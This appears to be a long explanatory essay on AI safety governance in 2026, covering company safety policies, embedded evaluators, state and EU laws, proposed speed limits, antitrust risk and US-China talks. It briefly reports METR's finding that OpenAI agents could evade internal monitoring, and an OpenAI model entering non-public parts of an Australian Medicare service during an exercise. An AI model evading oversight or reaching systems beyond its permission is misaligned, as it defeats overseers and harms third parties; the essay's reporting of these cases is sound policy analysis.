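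OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. If that was deliberate, OpenAI used a weak industry-wide promise to back away from its own stronger one.

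Karpf doubts that voluntary evaluators can be independent. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because governments require it and can fine them. He argues that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that one whom the company pays well will depend on it. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse in 2001. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators address part of this problem by excluding anyone who holds its shares or depends on it financially or operationally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But Accenture's planned investment gives it a reason to protect the relationship, and Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Amodei also wants governments to require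 embedded evaluators, and he included them in the legislation he proposed in November.

The findings evaluators have published so far partly answer Karpf. In October METR reported that OpenAI's agents could avoid its internal monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as Astra. According to NPR, a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development alarmed many people in the field. Outsiders with good access can evidently find and publish unwelcome facts, but nobody yet knows whether a company would let them do so if the finding threatened a major release.

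### Did a race to the top happen?

Amodei's race to the top depends partly on competition for recruits. He also expects rivals to adopt the safety techniques that a careful company publishes, and the public to oversee the industry better once it has detailed accounts of the risks. If he is right, good practices should spread from the company that started them.

Some safety commitments have spread from one company to others. Anthropic (2026) notes in its announcement of the February revision that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to its own policy within months. Several companies now use classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what models answer, to block help with biological weapons. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require safety frameworks partly modelled on the voluntary ones. Embedded evaluation spread fastest. OpenAI's Sam Altman made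 his pledge almost immediately after Anthropic made its own, but OpenAI's programme two months later was weaker than either pledge.

Safety practices spread more easily when they demand less of a company. Publishing a framework takes little effort, and screening for weapons need not delay a release by much. Stopping state-backed thieves and pausing development are far more demanding, and Anthropic now makes both depend on what other companies do. Its policy promises a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, but the company won't necessarily delay a model for this. Exceptions based on what rivals do may have spread too. Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024, and OpenAI introduced a comparable clause six months later.

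The order of events doesn't prove that companies copied Anthropic. METR had been promoting policies of this kind to several developers in 2023, the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit that year, and the Seoul commitments made frameworks an international expectation. Companies responding separately to the same requests would have produced a similar pattern. The evidence for Anthropic's influence is stronger for embedded evaluators, because Altman's pledge was so similar and came so soon.

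The strategy works best for the leading company, but Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an early case that suggests how. Anthropic had a version of Claude that spring and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's managers declared a "code red", and Google announced a competing chatbot within about ten weeks. ChatGPT's success clearly made Google hurry. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed that reaction by some months, but did not prevent it.

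Anthropic now has a larger part in setting the pace of AI development. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Amodei replies that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Judging whether Anthropic has made AI safer overall would require comparing the safeguards it spread with how much it sped up development, but nobody can observe what its rivals would have done without it. The spread of safeguards is easier to see, which may make the company's strategy look better than it is.

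### Staff who left

Some insiders have concluded that the strategy is failing. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

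The usual argument against resigning is that someone less careful would take the researcher's place. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has stayed despite putting the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, and he considers current models low-risk. Company staff also built the safeguards that spread across the industry. But the race to the top relies on companies competing for scarce researchers, who can therefore influence companies by leaving as well as by joining. Resignations probably have the most effect when those who leave explain publicly what would bring them back.

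### Why the reasons for a change are hard to establish

Competition is the simplest explanation for why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the company cites it prominently. But Anthropic also describes other difficulties. It could not tell whether its models had crossed some thresholds. The models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies were inconclusive, and stronger models were out before they ended. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And the strictest security standard, which RAND designed to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" for any company to meet. Any of these difficulties could have led to a similar revision even without competition. A company that expected to need a lot of money from investors also had a commercial reason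 not to promise to stop.

Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused and careless ones carried on, had "not yet arisen". So if competition caused Anthropic to change its promise, the company was responding to what it expected rivals to do. That fits the formal models. But outsiders can observe a rival's releases far more easily than a board's expectations, and a company can describe a decision it made for commercial reasons as a response to rivals.

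It is also hard to tell why companies become more careful. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after an embarrassing incident, but it was also preparing a much more dangerous model and facing close attention from the press. It later postponed its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". This may have been restraint, but Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. In the White House accord, companies promised some things they were already doing, and even perfect compliance with such promises is weak evidence that the promises had an effect.

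Conditional promises offer a better test, because the company has stated in advance what it will do. OpenAI has promised to announce it if it lowers its requirements under the 2025 clause, and critics can then check whether a rival had released a dangerous system first. Anthropic has promised that if its rivals show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay its highly capable models until it matches them. Regular data on capabilities would also help. In November OpenAI released figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. Mowshowitz called this "an excellent sign". If a company kept publishing such figures, they could show whether its progress slowed after it promised to pace itself, though a shortage of chips might cause the same slowdown.

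## What domestic law requires and what antitrust law allows

A law binds every competitor in a government's jurisdiction, while a company's safety promises bind only that company, which can rewrite them. If the penalty for racing is large enough, a careful developer no longer falls behind a careless domestic rival, and neither has to guess what the other will do.

Developers abroad can still gain ground. Suppose a foreign developer is six months behind two American ones and all three advance at the same speed. If a law slows the Americans to two thirds of that speed and the foreign developer keeps its pace, the foreign developer catches up in 18 months.

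Some laws apply to foreign companies that serve customers in the jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A Chinese developer has to follow the EU's rules if it has customers in Paris, but not if it sells only in China.

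### Four laws on frontier models

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so the American rules come from the states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because their laws are similar and developers operate nationwide. Dougherty (2026) reports in Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

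| Law | Who has the main duties | Outside check | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | None required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | None required | $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Independent audit every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
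| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission can test models itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

California counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not silence employees who report dangers. New York also requires a published framework.

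California gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents, or 24 hours in some urgent cases (ZwillGen), while New York gives them 72 hours (Pozza, Scott and White). New York's new enforcement office can accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's own (Davis Polk).

The EU requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines for these reports of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

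### Disclosure without a speed limit

None of these laws limits how fast a developer may advance. The Illinois audits check whether companies comply "with their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A company that promises to pause at a dangerous capability and then carries on should fail its audit, while one that never promised to pause can pass, which gives companies a reason to promise less. California's SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, and did not prevent it.

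The state fines are also tiny for companies of this size. At its recent rate, Anthropic spends $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The European fine is more serious, since a company with €100 billion in turnover could owe €3 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. But the EU's duties mainly concern models that reach the market, so they may largely not apply to a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

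Earlier proposals in California would have gone further by requiring outside audits and, for some AI, a "kill switch", according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

Disclosure can still support pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sustain restraint only if they detect a breach soon enough. A legal duty to report makes hiding a breach riskier. But the state laws let developers keep much of the most useful information confidential, and rivals can learn little from an incident report about how fast a company is developing AI.

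### Amodei's five principles

In June Amodei proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. On 30 November he went further, with an outline for a federal law that would also control speed. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
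2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release and can also block training or internal use, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

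The speed limit could be a waiting period. After training a model much more capable than its predecessors, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days.

The effect of such a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If it makes research 1.5 times as fast, a company that waits 90 days does work in that time that would have taken 60 days with the new model, so it loses 30 days. If the model makes research three times as fast, the company loses 60 days. In general, a wait of *w* days with a speed-up of *s* delays the company by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI helps only modestly, and a larger effect as self-improvement increases, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down. However, the delay is never longer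 than the wait itself, and a company could try to avoid the rule by advancing in steps too small for any new model to count as much stronger.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. With a speed-up of 1.5, that delays its work by less than five days. Its decision to delay training its next model from November to January is a larger sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company has also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

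To stop China from catching up while American companies slow down, Amodei would tighten export controls on chips, block Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and protect model weights and algorithms from theft. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. If these measures failed, the United States would lose more of its lead under a domestic speed limit than he expects.

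Congress has considered narrower proposals. A bipartisan House draft in June would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators discussed a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Amodei thinks federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, so that states can go further (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

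Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a vetoed bill would need many Republican votes to become law. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

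### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

The argument about fixed costs holds if every developer has to pay them. Suppose audits, testing and evaluators cost a developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. But a law with a revenue threshold of $500 million, like those of the three states, would exempt the smaller company, and the cost to a company just above the threshold would be at most 4% of revenue. Amodei's outline is also aimed at frontier models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a business that customises someone else's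 model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

An exempt small company can still release a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry especially about models that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A threshold based on tested capabilities would cover such models, though small developers would then have to pay for at least some tests.

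SB 53 was not a simple case of industry capture. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic as a supporter. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it. Most of the organised industry evidently did not expect to benefit. Anthropic might have expected to, since it already had a safety framework and its rivals would have to match it. Scientific American reports that sceptics saw an earlier call by the company for a pause as business strategy, partly because it came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares.

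Companies' own drafts may reveal more about their interests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed rules described the override of state laws in far more detail than the methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. If Congress passed such a plan before anyone had settled those details, companies would escape state law immediately and face effective federal rules later, if at all.

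Amodei says Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies down (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). But a rule that slows everyone can protect whoever is ahead. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and a follower's is 80. If the law lets each gain 10 points a year, the follower stays 20 points behind. If it instead caps both at 110 until they can show that going higher is safe, the follower can catch up. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to a ceiling. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross the next threshold.

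A ceiling is therefore better for competition than a limit on each company's growth. It would also help if evaluators' pay did not depend on the companies they inspect, and if companies had no say in licensing their rivals' evaluators. Sacks's objection is strongest against a law that leaves these matters to the leading developers.

### When slowing down together is illegal

Competing AI companies that agree to slow development before Congress acts risk violating antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two bakeries agree to bake less bread, their customers pay more, and courts treat the agreement as illegal whatever the bakers' motives. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly may look similar, because customers get a worse product for their money.

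Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to low prices and unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, since that is a question for Congress. Agreements about technology are not exempt. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for jointly holding back pollution-control equipment, and they settled. That agreement delayed a safety measure, whereas a slowdown in AI would be meant to protect the public, but the engineers' case suggests this difference may not be enough to make a slowdown agreement legal.

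A company can legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic has. Companies can also usually share safety research or information about incidents, provided they don't use this as cover for agreements on prices or release dates. Asking the government for regulation is generally protected, even when competitors ask together, and complying with a federal speed limit would be safe. The greatest legal risk comes from a shared limit on speed that no law requires, which Amodei proposed for developers in September.

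On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs say the companies reached much of the alleged agreement in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within a day. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

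The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that leaving safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies could itself "kill us all". To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the leaders made a commitment to one another, rather than merely expressing the same opinion, and that the commitment harmed subscribers. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

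Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Huamani, Altman replied that OpenAI could start building confidence in its safety without waiting for a waiver or a new law. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant safety practices and openness to evaluators, which each company can adopt on its own. An agreement between companies to limit how fast they develop AI is legally much riskier.

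Regulators could tell companies which discussions the government considers lawful, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission did in a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. Such guidance would not stop private lawsuits, in which successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Even if the Justice Department had promised not to sue, the subscribers could still have brought their case.

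Congress has sometimes given companies firmer protection. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that follow a government-approved voluntary agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. A similar provision for AI could cover safety standards and limits on the pace of development while excluding prices, wages and customers. Officials would need to attend the meetings and publish the terms, because leading companies could otherwise use a safety agreement to divide the market.

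### What the public says about speed

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law to slow it, so polls that describe a trade-off are the most informative about policy. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question presents slower development as a side effect of protecting people and their data, which is easier to support than slowness for its own sake. The question also doesn't cover how people would feel if another country kept racing.

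In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and few people would reject the condition "until it is proven safe". Still, two polls with different wordings and sponsors both found support for caution. Neither asked about a 90-day wait, an antitrust exemption or a speed limit that might let China catch up, so the polls are much better evidence that voters would accept some restraint than that they would support any particular law.

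## How the United States and China have dealt with each other over AI

Opponents of domestic limits on the pace of AI development usually argue that China would take the lead if American developers slowed down. They assume that the two countries are racing towards the same goal, but the evidence for that is mixed.

### Whether there is a race, and to what

The US government talks about AI as a race. An executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the administration called its AI plan that July *Winning the Race*. President Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

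Officials rarely say what would count as winning the AI race. It could mean building superintelligence first, selling the most chips and models, or making the best use of AI in industry and the armed forces. A country that falls behind in sales or use can catch up later, so only the contest to build superintelligence looks permanently winnable.

China's official plans emphasise putting AI to use. Its State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields such as manufacturing, health care and public services. It sets no target date for AGI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that leading powers have gained less from inventing general technologies than from spreading them through their economies, which is a reason to think China's strategy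 could be sound. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), finds little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence, and warns that American talk of a race could start one.

DeepSeek's founder has called AGI the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that his company was working towards artificial superintelligence. The Chinese government's interest in applications may be partly due to a shortage of advanced chips, since a country with few of them gets more from using existing models widely than from training enormous new ones. If so, the government's priorities could change once China had more chips.

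Whether the United States and China race could depend on what the United States believes about China's aims. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States holds off once it thinks China is unlikely to build superintelligence.

### The gap in computing power

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took three months on Colossus 2 would take about 43 months at the Huawei site, if both used their chips equally well. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

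The estimate compares two sites, so it does not measure the gap between the countries. Chinese developers can combine several data centres or rent computing power abroad. They can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, which helps explain why the best Chinese models are only some months behind even though Chinese chips are much further behind. The shortage would matter more if recursive self-improvement accelerated, because a developer would then need a lot of compute to run its AI researchers as well as to train its models.

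### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

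That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls the nuclear statement the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without them. Expectations were modest, and Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

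Before meeting Xi in Washington on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). At the meeting, Xi urged safeguards (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

Both governments published accounts of what they had agreed. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same two things but calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's term,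 but the Chinese document uses "AI". If "SI incidents" meant only incidents involving the most advanced systems, the two countries would have different ideas of what to report.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had led preparations for the channel, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

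After that meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). On the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). Trump's statements are compatible if he would accept a few limits agreed with China but none imposed by an international body. Xi's position also suits China's interests, because rules that slow everyone's progress hold back whichever country is ahead the most.

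The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI. He said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but omits the military understanding and the guardrails.

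| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Agreed, in a published document | Agreed, in a published document |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed, in a published document | Agreed, in a published document |
| Human control of AI in general | On the agenda, according to Bessent | Xi called for it |
| Methods for testing models before release | On the agenda, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
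| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | Not mentioned |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Not mentioned |

China has not publicly committed to the last three items. Bessent's account could still be accurate, since official summaries are short and leave things out, but he was describing what he presented as a major achievement of the trip.

### What an understanding without a text leaves open

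Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. Bessent described it in two ways. In the first, a person would be involved in "any military decisions", which would cover every target that an AI system chooses. In the second, no major operation would be launched without a person, so a general could approve a campaign in the morning and leave the targets to machines for the rest of the day.

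Even the stricter version could mean little in practice. If an AI system proposes 1,200 targets in 24 hours and one officer is always on duty to approve them, the officer has an average of 72 seconds for each. An agreement could require a minimum review time or specify what information the officer must see, but each side would still have to trust the other's word. A drone's software determines whether it waits for approval, and its owner can change that software without any outward sign.

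The incident channel has an agreed purpose but no published rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what would happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who draws on Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow and worries that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

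A warning that an incident was an accident helps only if a country would be less likely to send it after an attack than after a real accident. Suppose AI agents running in China break into an American power company, and American officials think that an accident and an attack are equally likely. If China would promptly report 80% of accidents but send a false report after only 20% of attacks, a warning raises the probability of an accident to 80%, and silence lowers it to 20%. Once a channel exists, failing to use it therefore looks hostile. If China stayed silent because it considered the incident too minor to report, the channel would have made the misunderstanding worse, so it matters that the two countries agree on how serious an incident must be to report.

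Governments also can't report what companies haven't told them. EconoTimes notes that in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, the US government would have needed to hear from OpenAI before China noticed the intrusion. California's 15-day deadline for most incident reports is far too long for that.

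The talks still have some value despite these gaps. As Edelman says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), the dialogue depends on mutual interest, not mutual trust. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow topics, such as technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Such narrow cooperation can reduce accidents and misunderstandings, but it does not slow either side's AI development.

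Working-level officials can add detail. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the two militaries have also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". A signed memorandum would be more likely to survive a change of government than a statement made in an interview.

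### The dispute over export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It has sometimes relaxed the rules, and in December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. Bessent says the H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. The November restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

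Supporters say the controls make it safer for the United States to slow down. In the earlier example, the foreign developer starts six months behind. Without controls, it catches up 18 months after a law slows its American rivals to two thirds of full speed. If controls slow the foreign developer to five sixths of full speed, it needs 36 months, and if they slow it to two thirds, it never catches up. Amodei combines a domestic speed limit with tighter controls for this reason.

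There is good evidence that the controls have an effect. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that chips, not power, limit Chinese data centres, and DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that chip restrictions were a bigger problem for his company than money. There is much less evidence that the United States is using the time its lead allows to be careful. Anthropic's delay of about six weeks is one example, but the Department of War has told its commanders to put speed first.

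Export controls could also give the United States leverage, because it can offer to relax them. The two countries made a trade of this kind in late 2025, when China suspended new restrictions on rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. But neither side promised any restraint in AI. The deal showed that China has leverage too, and American companies still worry about rare-earth supplies.

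Opponents reply that controls push China to build its own industry. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 as China develops domestic alternatives, although he thinks these are "probably many years behind". TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Chinese chips are therefore good enough for some of the work that Nvidia's would otherwise do, but answering users' questions is easier than training a frontier model, so this does not show that China has closed the gap.

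China wanted independence in chips well before the US export controls of 2022, and had set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014. But the controls gave Chinese AI companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips, a strong reason to support that aim. The controls also weaken some of the leverage they give the United States, because China will not give up much to get Nvidia's H200 if it no longer wants the chip.

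The claim that controls harden rivalry is more difficult to test. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new restrictions, and Xi still called for cooperation on safety, so tightening the rules does not automatically end talks. But it may limit what they can achieve. A Chinese official could see a freeze on capabilities combined with a ban on chips as a plan to keep China permanently in second place.

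Giving China more chips in return for limits on AI would be risky because, as in Gan's model of a pause, a state would need chips to break such limits quickly. Tariff cuts, access to American AI services, or chips suited mainly to running finished models would be safer to offer. According to Brookings, the two governments have yet to settle China's access to American models and how their talks relate to chip controls, among other questions.

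Strict export controls may preserve the American lead but make a later agreement harder to check. American officials can keep some track of Nvidia chips that China buys under licence, but they know less about chips that China makes itself or that smugglers bring in. The controls look most useful if the United States intends to spend the next few years negotiating and slowing down, and least useful if it intends to keep racing until China catches up.

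### When security agencies lean on companies

Rivalry with China also affects how governments treat their own companies. Anthropic asked the Department of War to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military work.

In August a federal court in California found that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the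 full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing in October. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government has a serious argument that an army can't depend on a weapon its supplier might switch off in a war, and that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight. But a supplier can't enforce limits on how its models are used without some influence over them. Under the appeals court's reasoning, a supplier can lose government business because it has that influence, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

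The dispute also bears on Bessent's Shenzhen understanding with China, which has no published text. A clause in Anthropic's contract would have been a written American commitment on autonomous weapons. The government may sincerely intend to keep humans involved in military decisions even though it refused to let a company require it.

OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography and told the government. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) reports that in early December the National Security Agency asked them to pause this research and wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and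 that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

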